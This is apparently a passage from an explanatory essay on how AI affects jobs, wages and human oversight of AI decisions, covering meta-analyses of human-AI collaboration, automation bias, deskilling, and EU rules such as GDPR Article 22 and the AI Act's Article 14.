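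Evidence from He's software firm supports part of this view. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44 per cent in codebases started since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, which was not statistically significant. Old systems do seem to slow AI down. But the firm also went from almost no AI-written changes to about 90 per cent within roughly a year, and it gave much of the supervision to AI as well. Human supervision is slow, so companies have the same reason to remove it as any other slow step. Adoption will probably be slower in hospitals and courts, where errors can do serious harm and rules are strict, but a delay does not mean that people will keep these jobs permanently.

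### The Turing Trap

Replacing workers with AI may benefit a company but not its workers. In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether it could imitate a person's answers. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that too much focus on imitating people leads companies to build substitutes for them. Workers whom a machine can replace lose the power to demand a share of the wealth it creates, and come to depend on whoever controls it. If AI instead helps people do new things, employers still need them, and Brynjolfsson thinks the resulting new products and services would create far more value. He wants to remove what he sees as excessive incentives to replace workers, not to slow AI down.

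*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) objects that the distinction between replacing and helping workers is vague and that researchers have not tested it enough. It also places more blame on an economy that concentrates the wealth from machines than on Turing's test, and argues that Brynjolfsson's framing hides the possibility of democratic control over technology.

The distinction between assisting and replacing people is hard to apply. The customer-support assistant helped workers solve 15 per cent more problems, which means 87 workers can solve as many as 100 could before. If the number of customer problems stays the same, the company can cut 13 jobs without directly replacing anyone.

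If Brynjolfsson is right about bargaining power, AI should hold down pay where it can do people's work. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, drawing on records of what people use Claude for. Edlich and Slok estimate a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth after 2023 in the occupations where AI use was highest, and find no effect on employment. They conclude that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay.

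This fits Brynjolfsson's argument, but it is weak evidence that AI was the cause. The decline was largest among service workers, at 24.3 per cent. Low-paid Americans had received unusually large raises as the economy reopened after the pandemic, so their wage growth might have slowed anyway.

Some workers may be losing out before they are hired. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* in November 2026 with RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. According to Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*, the researchers found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to people "not being hired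 in the first place" rather than to layoffs.

These figures do not show that AI caused the gap, because they only compare employment with a trend line. The researchers say higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The report has somewhat more direct evidence on entry-level jobs. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. But if those industries hired unusually many beginners during the boom, the share would have fallen even without AI.

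### AI that makes workers more valuable

The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson think that companies invest too little in AI that helps workers. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they blame badly aligned incentives for companies and developers, the tendency to stay on a path once taken, and an ideology that favours replacing people. They propose nine policy directions, including investment in health care and education, tax reform, stronger antitrust enforcement, and intellectual property rights over workers' expertise. Such rights might, for example, let the best support workers charge when an AI system learns from their conversations.

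The short summary *Building pro-worker AI* (2026) defines pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable". In *wtf is pro worker ai*, the economist Joshua Gans complains that he still doesn't know what the term means after reading the paper. He would rather judge technologies by whether their benefits exceed their harms and whether they make incomes more equal.

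The customer-support assistant made beginners more productive, but it may have made experts' skills less valuable, since beginners could now do more of what only experts could do before. A government that wanted to subsidise pro-worker AI would find it hard to classify a tool like this, because it would have to decide which group's interests to prioritise.

### Taxes, liability and product design

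Governments and developers can affect whether a company keeps people without deciding which technologies are pro-worker. Payroll tax, for example, adds to the cost of the reviewer's time, but companies don't pay it on software. Suppose reviewing a report costs €120, including €30 of payroll tax, and the delay costs another €30. If the AI's error rate is 3.5 per cent, the review prevents €140 of losses. The company will drop the review because the total cost is €150, but would keep it without the tax, when the total would be €120.

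*AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US, whose partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, is also exploring changes to corporate taxes to keep people in work. But a tax change would not always be enough. If the AI's error rate fell to 1 per cent, the review would prevent only €40 of losses and would not be worth its cost even if the payroll tax were abolished.

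Liability law changes how much of the loss the company has to pay. If customers bear four-fifths of the €5,000 loss from an error, the company loses only €1,000. At an error rate of 5 per cent, the review then saves the company €40, although it prevents €200 of losses overall. The company will drop a review that is worth more than it costs, unless the law makes it pay for the whole loss.

European consumer credit rules create a similar imbalance. A bank that lends to someone who cannot repay generally has to honour the contract and bears much of the loss, while most of the harm from a wrongful rejection falls on the applicant. The bank therefore has more reason to pay people to check approvals than rejections.

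Developers can also design products that ask for human attention only where it matters. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* describes how Operator, an early OpenAI agent, booked restaurants and bought concert tickets by itself but handed control to the user to enter passwords and payment details. In the report example, a developer could have the AI link each claim to its source so the reviewer doesn't have to search for it. If this cut the review from two hours to thirty minutes, and the reviewer missed no more errors than before, the review and the delay would cost about €37.50. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the review would still prevent €80 of losses, so the company would have a reason to keep the reviewer.

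## Do people using AI decide better than AI alone?

When a company pays someone to check an AI system's work, the checked work is often no better than the AI's own. Researchers measure the gain over people alone, which is how much better people perform with AI than without it. They also look for synergy, which means that people and AI together outperform whichever of the two does better alone. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70 per cent of patients correctly, an AI system 80 per cent, and the doctor using the system 75 per cent. The doctor has gained from the AI, but there is no synergy, and the patients would do better with the AI alone.

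### What 420 papers found

The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, which pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53). But in the experiments that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

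The measure is Hedges' g, which puts results in different units, such as exam marks and minutes, on a single scale:

g = J × (average of one group − average of the other) / s

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread within the groups. J corrects for the tendency of small experiments to overstate the difference. It is about 0.96 with ten people in each group and almost 1 with a hundred.

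Suppose people who take a test alone average 60 marks, with a standard deviation of 20. A g of 0.53 means that people with AI average about 71. If the marks follow a bell curve, the average person with AI beats about 70 per cent of people without it. A g of −0.35 means that people with AI average 7 marks less than people alone or AI alone, whichever scores higher.

The gain over people alone comes from 451 experiments, but the shortfall against AI alone comes from only the 54 of them that also tested the AI by itself, with 171 effect sizes. Those 54 may not be typical. For example, if researchers tend to test the AI by itself when they expect it to do well, the average shortfall will be larger than it would be across all tasks.

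### How firm the shortfall is

The shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.52 to −0.18, and when Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight experiments with extreme results, the shortfall shrank to −0.20 but remained statistically significant. However, the average is a poor guide to any particular bank or hospital, because about 94 per cent of the variation in the results reflects real differences between experiments, such as in the task, the people and the AI system, rather than sampling error.

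The comparison is also a little unfair to people using AI. When people and AI are tested separately and the higher score becomes the benchmark, that score will sometimes be higher only by luck. An organisation that has to choose between them beforehand can't wait to see which scores higher. Using the higher score probably makes the shortfall look somewhat larger than it is, mainly in small experiments where people and AI are about equally good.

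AI agents did nearly all the work of the meta-analysis. OpenAI models selected 2,403 of 15,495 records by their abstracts, read the papers they could obtain, kept 420 and extracted the numbers. An Anthropic model then checked random samples of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers, and found no incorrect average, standard deviation or sample size. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each stage, but they call this a sanity check and want larger independent audits. Errors in the extraction could shift the averages, though they would have to be heavily biased in one direction to turn a shortfall into synergy.

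The same researchers had found this result before, which is the best reason to believe it. Their 2024 meta-analysis covered 370 effect sizes, mostly from older AI that classified or predicted things, and hardly any of its studies appear in the new one. It found that people using AI did better than people alone (by an effect size of 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (by 0.23). The new shortfall is larger, but its confidence interval includes the old figure, so the difference is not good evidence that people have become worse at using AI.

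The older analysis also found that the outcome depended on who was better at the task. People using AI did better than either people or AI alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This makes sense if people are reasonably good at spotting the mistakes of a system that knows less than they do. In the new analysis, AI improved people's performance most when it was better at the task than they were.

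Both analyses cover models older than the ones people use now, because the new analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take months or years to publish.

### A hundred cases

People can decide better with AI than without it and still do worse than the AI alone. In a made-up example, a person and an AI system each judge the same 100 cases.

| Who is right | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both | 62 |
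| Only the AI | 18 |
| Only the person | 8 |
| Neither | 12 |

The person alone gets 70 cases right, and the AI alone gets 80. If the person could always tell which of them was right, they would get 88 right together, so the pair could do better than either alone.

Now let the person see the AI's answers and make the final decision. Suppose they keep a share p of the 8 answers that only they had right, and wrongly override the AI in a share q of the 18 that only it had right. If they leave the other cases as they are, the number of correct decisions is

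62 + 8p + 18(1 − q) = 80 + 8p − 18q.

A person using the AI beats the AI's 80 only when 8p is greater than 18q. Even someone who never gives up a correct answer (p = 1) must override the AI in fewer than 44 per cent of the cases where only the AI is right.

Measurements of real behaviour suggest that people miss this target. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether a defendant would be arrested again. People kept their own correct answer in 80 per cent of cases where the AI disagreed with it, but adopted the AI's correct answer in only 34 per cent of cases where their own was wrong.

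Those rates correspond to p = 0.80 and q = 0.66. In the example, when the two disagree, the person keeps 6.4 of their own 8 correct answers but rejects 11.9 of the AI's 18. They end up with about 74.5 correct decisions, which is better than the 70 they would get alone but worse than the AI's 80. Both meta-analyses found the same pattern. To match the AI, the person would have to accept its advice in about 64 per cent of the disagreements where it is right, nearly twice the measured rate.

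Synergy requires people to tell good advice from bad, so trusting the AI more is not enough. Someone who always follows it has p = 0 and q = 0 and gets exactly 80, and their approval is only nominal.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People find this hard partly because they don't know how much of the AI's evidence they have already seen. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, built a mathematical model of the problem. It measures the value of information, v, by how much the information could reduce the expected loss from a decision if someone used it perfectly. Let H be what the person knows and A what the AI reports. Then

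- the AI can add at most v(A, H) − v(H) to the person's decision;
- the person can add at most v(A, H) − v(A) to the AI's.

A perfect reasoner would never do worse with both sources than with one, because they could ignore the other. Real people combine them imperfectly, and Amin and colleagues call the resulting loss a behavioural penalty. AI advice makes a person's decisions worse when this penalty exceeds what the AI adds. By the same reasoning, a person with AI beats the AI alone only when what the person adds exceeds the penalty. In the 100 cases, the person can add at most 8 correct decisions to the AI's 80, but loses 13.5 through mistakes in using the advice.

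The main focus of the model is correlation neglect, the mistake of treating two opinions as independent when they rest on the same evidence. Suppose a patient has a 20 per cent chance of a disease before a scan, and the scan shows a sign that is four times as common in people who have the disease. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, or 50 per cent. An AI system that has read the same scan also reports that it points to the disease. If the doctor treats this as new evidence and multiplies the odds by four again, the estimate rises to 80 per cent. A doctor who operates when the estimate is above 70 per cent would then operate, although the patient's chance of having the disease is still 50 per cent.

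In the model, the best arrangement depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has and on how good the AI is.

| Overlap in information | Weak AI | Better AI | Very strong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Person with AI | Person with AI | AI alone |
| Intermediate | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
| High | Person alone | Person or AI alone, whichever is better | AI alone |

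At every level of overlap, the AI alone eventually does better than the person and AI together. As the AI improves, the person has less to add, but combining their judgments badly still causes errors. This assumes that people do not get better at using AI. An AI system that showed which of its evidence the doctor had already seen would reduce double counting and extend the period in which the two do best together.

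People also misuse advice in ways other than double counting. In Berger's datasets, they mostly gave too little weight to advice that contradicted their own judgment, and double counting seems to have been a smaller problem. Other studies have found that people accept bad advice too readily, particularly when they are short of time or know that the AI usually does better than they do.

### Confidence that means little

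A person could ignore an AI system's weaker answers if the system's confidence scores were accurate. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, tested this in a trivia tournament with 16 AI agents and 23 experienced players in nine teams. In one part of the game, a team first agreed on an answer, then saw two AI teammates' answers, explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer.

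When the players and an AI disagreed, using the AI's stated confidence to work out who was right did little better than chance. In another part of the game, after the start of a clue about a large-headed man with a multicoloured top hat, one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 per cent confidence, but the correct answer was Christ.

When the players' first answer was wrong and one of the two AIs agreed with it, they failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5 per cent of the time. Strong teams were especially prone to this. The players took agreement as confirmation, although they and the AI may have made the same mistake for the same reason. This resembles the double counting in Amin's model.

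Explanations do not always help. In Vaccaro's meta-analysis, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI explained its answer. In the trivia tournament, explanations that cited specific clues in the question made players 12 per cent more likely to abandon a wrong answer. But players also trusted superficial features, such as the presence of quotations, that did not predict whether the AI was right. In one of Berger's datasets, expert dermatologists did no better with explained advice than with unexplained advice.

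### Combining answers by rule

If people are bad at judging advice, one solution is to have people and AI models answer separately and then combine their answers. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, simulated such groups using more than 40,000 diagnoses that medical professionals and five AI models gave for over 2,100 written cases. Groups of AI models outperformed 85 per cent of the individual professionals, but mixed groups of several people and several models were the most accurate. Adding just one model to a group of people, or one person to a group of models, helped considerably.

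Mixed groups did well because people and models made different mistakes. When the models failed, a person often knew the correct diagnosis. The advantage was greatest on open-ended questions. If a question has only two possible answers, two wrong answers always match. But if there are fifty plausible diseases, a person and a model that are both wrong will usually name different ones, so agreement between them is strong evidence that they are right.

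This is good evidence that people have knowledge that AI models lack. It is weaker evidence about what happens in a clinic, because no doctor in the simulated groups saw a model's answer or argued with a colleague, and the cases were written descriptions rather than real patients. The models were also from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes for a person to correct.

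Berger and colleagues tested a simpler rule. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It worked because the second person sided with a correct AI in 71 per cent of disagreements, while people who received the AI's answer as advice adopted it in only 34 per cent.

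The rule has a drawback, which is that the second person also sided with the AI more often when it was wrong, and rejected its answer in only 47 per cent of those cases. In the 100-case example, these rates give

62 + 8 × 0.47 + 18 × 0.71 ≈ 78.5

correct decisions. That is four more than with ordinary advice but still slightly fewer than the AI gets alone. The averages for the real datasets are more favourable. The AI was right in disagreements that made up 21 per cent of all cases, and wrong in disagreements that made up 13 per cent. The tie-breaker therefore rescued about 6 cases in 100 from the AI's mistakes and spoiled about 6 that it had right, which leaves the rule level with the AI alone.

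So the tie-breaking rule is a better way to keep people involved than ordinary advice, but these averages give no reason to expect that it will generally beat the AI. It also takes more work, since 22 to 49 per cent of cases needed a second person, and it depends on people being able to do the task. On a set of fake and genuine hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, and the rule did worse than AI advice with explanations. Berger and colleagues also only simulated the rule, by pairing up people who had judged the cases separately.

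### Dividing the work

People and AI can also avoid disagreements by doing different parts of a job. In Vaccaro's meta-analysis, experiments that divided some of the work between them showed a larger gain over people alone and better synergy. The synergy finding is tentative (p = 0.031) because the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways.

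In theory, though, there is good reason to expect people using AI to decide better than AI alone. Suppose the person does better than the AI on 20 of the 100 cases, and these are of a recognisable type, such as patients with several illnesses at once.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Each takes its better type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 unusual cases | 16 right | 11 right | 16 right (person) |
| 80 ordinary cases | 54 right | 69 right | 69 right (AI) |
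| All 100 | 70 right | 80 right | 85 right |

The person and the AI are each as good as before, but together they now get 85 cases right, five more than the AI alone. Nobody has to decide in the middle of a case whether to believe the AI, but someone has to know beforehand which cases it handles badly, and these can change with every new model.

The trivia tournament suggests that people can learn this fairly well. In the part of the game where any player could interrupt a question to answer it, teams could mute an AI teammate they distrusted. They muted their AIs more on subjects where the AIs were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning. Muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams, and those eight achieved 79 per cent of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But only 9 per cent of the muting decisions came at the best moment, and most came too late.

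The tournament is also one of the clearer cases of synergy. When teams discussed the AIs' suggestions, they did better than either the players or the AIs alone. They gave a correct final answer in 5.5 per cent of cases where neither the players nor the AIs had been right at first. The 100-case example leaves this out because it assumes that nobody solves the 12 cases both got wrong. With practice, the teams' share of wrong answers fell from 28 to 18 per cent over successive rounds.

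But the organisers had asked for questions that would let people and AIs make up for each other's weaknesses. People struggled with precise facts and links between distant subjects, while the AIs struggled with cultural references and indirect hints. The AIs ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the most accurate got about 80 per cent of the questions right. The tournament shows that skilled people working with AI can do better than either alone when both have something to contribute, but not how often that is the case in ordinary work.

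### Microsoft's diagnostic system and unaided doctors

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) presented a study, published in *Science*, of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step. A language model plays a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, challenge one another and choose tests. According to the abstract, quoted in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2 per cent of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1 per cent for generalist doctors. On 325 emergency cases that were more typical, it scored 80.3 per cent and the doctors 46.8 per cent.

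*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the test in detail. The doctor or the AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions or orders tests. A second AI model has the full case file and reveals only what each question or test would show. If the file doesn't mention a test that was ordered, this model generates a plausible result, so that a missing result doesn't give away that the test was irrelevant. A third model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or higher counts as correct because the patient's treatment would be much the same as for the correct diagnosis.

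The doctors in that version scored only 20 per cent, but they worked under unusual restrictions. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that they could not use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI. The published study is fairer. In it, doctors with textbooks and online references scored 36 per cent and those without them scored 22 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

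None of these aids was an AI assistant. The study therefore compares AI alone with people alone, and does not show how well doctors would do with MAI-DxO. It also compares the system with individual generalists, although a hospital would normally send such difficult cases to specialists.

Still, the scores limit how much a doctor could improve on the AI by overriding it. If the AI is right in 83 of 100 difficult cases and a doctor in 36, the doctor can be right where the AI is wrong in at most 17. If their mistakes are unrelated, only the doctor is right in about 6 cases and only the AI in about 53. A doctor who corrected the AI in all 6 would then have to override it wrongly in fewer than about 11 per cent of those 53 to do better than the AI alone. At the rates that Berger and colleagues measured on other tasks, a doctor using the AI would get about 53 of the 100 cases right in total, well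 above 36 but well below 83.

This is only an illustration, since doctors might defer more to a system with such a record. They might also contribute in ways the test leaves out, such as noticing that a patient is confused or hiding something. Microsoft intends to have patients at a Boston hospital talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those doctors make independently. That comparison will not test synergy, which would require another group of doctors who see the system's assessment before they decide.

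### Chess after Deep Blue

Chess has had strong computers for longer than medicine has, and players have long experimented with using them during games. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion. The following year, Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games without computers shortly before. The computers kept both men from making tactical blunders, which removed much of Kasparov's advantage.

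In 2005, an online chess tournament let people and computers enter in any combination. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were skilled at running several programs, comparing their suggestions and deciding which positions to examine more deeply. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with machines could matter more than strength at chess. Many people have since cited the tournament as evidence that a person with a computer will beat a computer alone.

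The programs kept improving, however. The best chess programs now have ratings roughly 700 points above the best human players. Ratings for people and programs come from separate competitions, so the gap is approximate, but the standard formula for the expected score,

1 / (1 + 10^(700/400)),

gives the person less than 2 points in 100 games. Someone at that level who overrules the program will nearly always make the move worse.

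The 100-case example shows the same decline. Suppose the person always gets 70 cases right while the AI improves.

| AI's score alone | Only the AI is right | Only the person is right | Wrong overrides the person can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 18 | 8 | Under 44% |
| 90 | 24 | 4 | Under 17% |
| 98 | 29 | 1 | Under 3.5% |

The last column assumes that the person never gives up a correct answer. When the AI gets 98 cases right, the person can correct only one of its mistakes. Wrongly overruling the AI in just one of the 29 cases where it alone is right would cancel out that benefit.

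People still use programs in correspondence chess, where the rules allow computer help and players have days for each move. Players choose which lines to analyse and for how long. But nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws, so the results barely show whether one person adds more to the program's play than another.

Chess is an extreme case, because a program can see everything on the board that a person can. In the terms of Amin's model, their information overlaps almost completely, so people could add only better judgement, and they lost that advantage as the programs improved. A loan officer with local knowledge, or a nurse who has watched a patient all night, knows something that the AI does not. Such people can keep improving on the AI's decisions even when it reasons better than they do, as long as it lacks that information. Often, though, the easiest way to use what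 they know would be to tell the AI and let it decide.

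## When a person must approve, who really decides?

An organisation can require a person to approve each of an AI system's recommendations, even if the system is very accurate. But if the approval is only nominal, as when a loan officer approves two hundred contracts in a morning, the AI system in effect makes the decisions.

### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. People follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Green (2021) gives examples from policing in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. London police who checked the matches of a live facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong.

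This seems to conflict with the experiments that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, in which people mostly gave the AI's advice too little weight. Much of the difference probably arises because people in those experiments already had their own answers and were reluctant to drop them, whereas a police officer who starts with a match on a screen has no earlier opinion to defend.

Poland's job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but rarely did. This suggests their approval was a formality, but does not prove it, because they would also have made few changes if the program was nearly always right. To tell who was really deciding, we would need to know whether the clerks would have noticed a wrong profile.

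### Effort, time and blame

People may accept advice even when they know they would do better themselves, because checking takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe this with a simple model. A person who considers only their own reward will accept the AI's answer if

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

Here P_AI is the chance that the AI is right, and P_H is the chance that the person would be right after working through the case. λ is the burden of that effort on the person, γ is their gain from a correct decision, and β is their loss from a wrong one.

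Suppose a loan officer who works through the file is right 85 per cent of the time on a certain type of application, and the AI is right 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision is worth €4 to the officer, a mistake costs them €6, and they value the effort of working through the file at €2. Accepting the AI's answer is worth 0.70 × 4 − 0.30 × 6 = €1.00 to the officer on average, and doing the work is worth 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 6 − 2 = €0.50, so the officer accepts the AI's answer. If each mistake costs the bank €5,000, that choice saves the officer €2 of effort but costs the bank an average of €750 per application.

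When time is short, effort spent on one case leaves less time for the rest. An officer who has to approve two hundred contracts in a four-hour morning has 72 seconds for each, so spending ten minutes on one doubtful contract uses up the time for eight.

Holstein and colleagues gave 180 people five minutes to classify 30 distorted photographs with an AI's help. Those who earned a flat reward for each correct answer accepted the AI's suggestion about half the time without trying to classify the photograph themselves. They did this even for 22 per cent of the photographs that people usually classify better than the AI. Everyone had the same time limit, so the experiment does not show how much of this was due to time pressure.

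Fear of blame can have the same effect even when checking takes no effort. Suppose the officer has already read the file and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the AI is wrong. With the same rewards, following the AI is worth 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 6 = −€2 on average. If a mistake costs €6 either way, overriding it is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = €0, so the officer should override. But if managers punish mistaken overrides more harshly, so that each one costs the officer more than €11, the officer does better by following advice they think is probably wrong.

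The evidence on blame comes from cases rather than experiments. After the wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, who had used a facial recognition system that their superiors chose. Yet Green notes that the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

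Fear of blame may sometimes lead people to override the machine. American judges often override recommendations to release defendants before trial, and keep them in jail. One plausible reason is that a released defendant who commits a crime makes the judge's mistake public, while nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. People who fear blame will tend to risk whichever mistake is harder to see, whether or not the AI agrees.

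### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer must also be able to do the task, and people who rely on AI may get less practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen, and the doctor decides what to do about them.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures to 22.4 per cent of 648, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. The drop was probably not due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval,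 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). But Budzyń and colleagues did not assign procedures at random, so differences in patients, the season or another change at the centres could explain the drop.

A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

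| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients and procedures, neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before.

The trial was prospective and larger, but it doesn't refute the Polish study. Its confidence interval for experienced doctors allows a drop of about five percentage points. The AI also made no measurable difference to these doctors while they used it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

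Even so, the results from Pedersen and colleagues matter for anyone who expects AI to train its own supervisors. The AI helped participants while it was on, but the study found no lasting improvement. Together, the two studies make loss of skill a reasonable worry, but they don't establish that it happens. They also cover only months, and a doctor who has worked with AI for a whole career might be in a very different position.

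### When a score becomes a decision

Even a skilled reviewer needs something to check the AI's answer against. A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for the underlying data, it told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it refused to reveal which factors it used and how it weighted them because it considered this a trade secret. It also said that lenders made the actual decisions. But a lender generally does not know how the agency calculated the score, so neither company could both explain the refusal and take responsibility for it.

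The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

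The German credit agency SCHUFA could argue that it had not made any decision, because banks decided whether to lend. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that calculating a credit score is a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's final act counted, the agency would escape the rules even though its score largely determined the outcome.

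Under the ruling, who legally makes a decision depends on how the computer's output is used, not on who signs the letter. Even a system that only estimates the chance of default can be the legal decision-maker. But the CJEU did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score for this to apply. If a bank rejects 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, the score clearly plays a determining role. If it rejects 60 after looking at their income and savings, lawyers could argue either way. The case also involved two separate companies, so it is less clear how the reasoning applies when a bank calculates the score itself and an employee approves the result.

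Lawmakers may still change Article 22. The European Commission proposed to move away from the article's current form, a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights campaigners. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise between member states had dropped the idea. In October 2026, the member states agreed on a position on the wider set of changes for negotiations with the European Parliament and the Commission, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing article and the SCHUFA ruling still apply.

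### The duty to allow oversight

The EU's AI Act addresses the problem through the design of the system. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, and requires developers to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names.

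The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They will cover systems already in use by then only if the design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit system for years without meeting Article 14.

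The article sets a stricter rule for facial recognition and other remote biometric identification, requiring two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But where EU or national lawmakers consider this disproportionate, they can exempt police and border authorities, so the rule might not cover a case like the one in Detroit.

A person who can override a system may still lack a good reason or enough time to do so. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law concentrates on developers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a developer can put a warning on the loan officer's screen, but the bank decides whether the officer has 72 seconds or ten minutes.

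### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks such rules can do harm. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. He argues that most research shows people cannot do what these policies require. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and often do no better when they are given an explanation of the advice.

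Green's second argument is that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court was worried about errors and bias, but let judges use the scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the court needed to know whether it was good enough.

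Officials can also describe the same system in two ways. Austria's employment service used an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers would get. The service praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics raised concerns, it called the result just a "second opinion" that a person would review. An agency that does this can take credit for the algorithm's successes and still blame its staff when something goes wrong.

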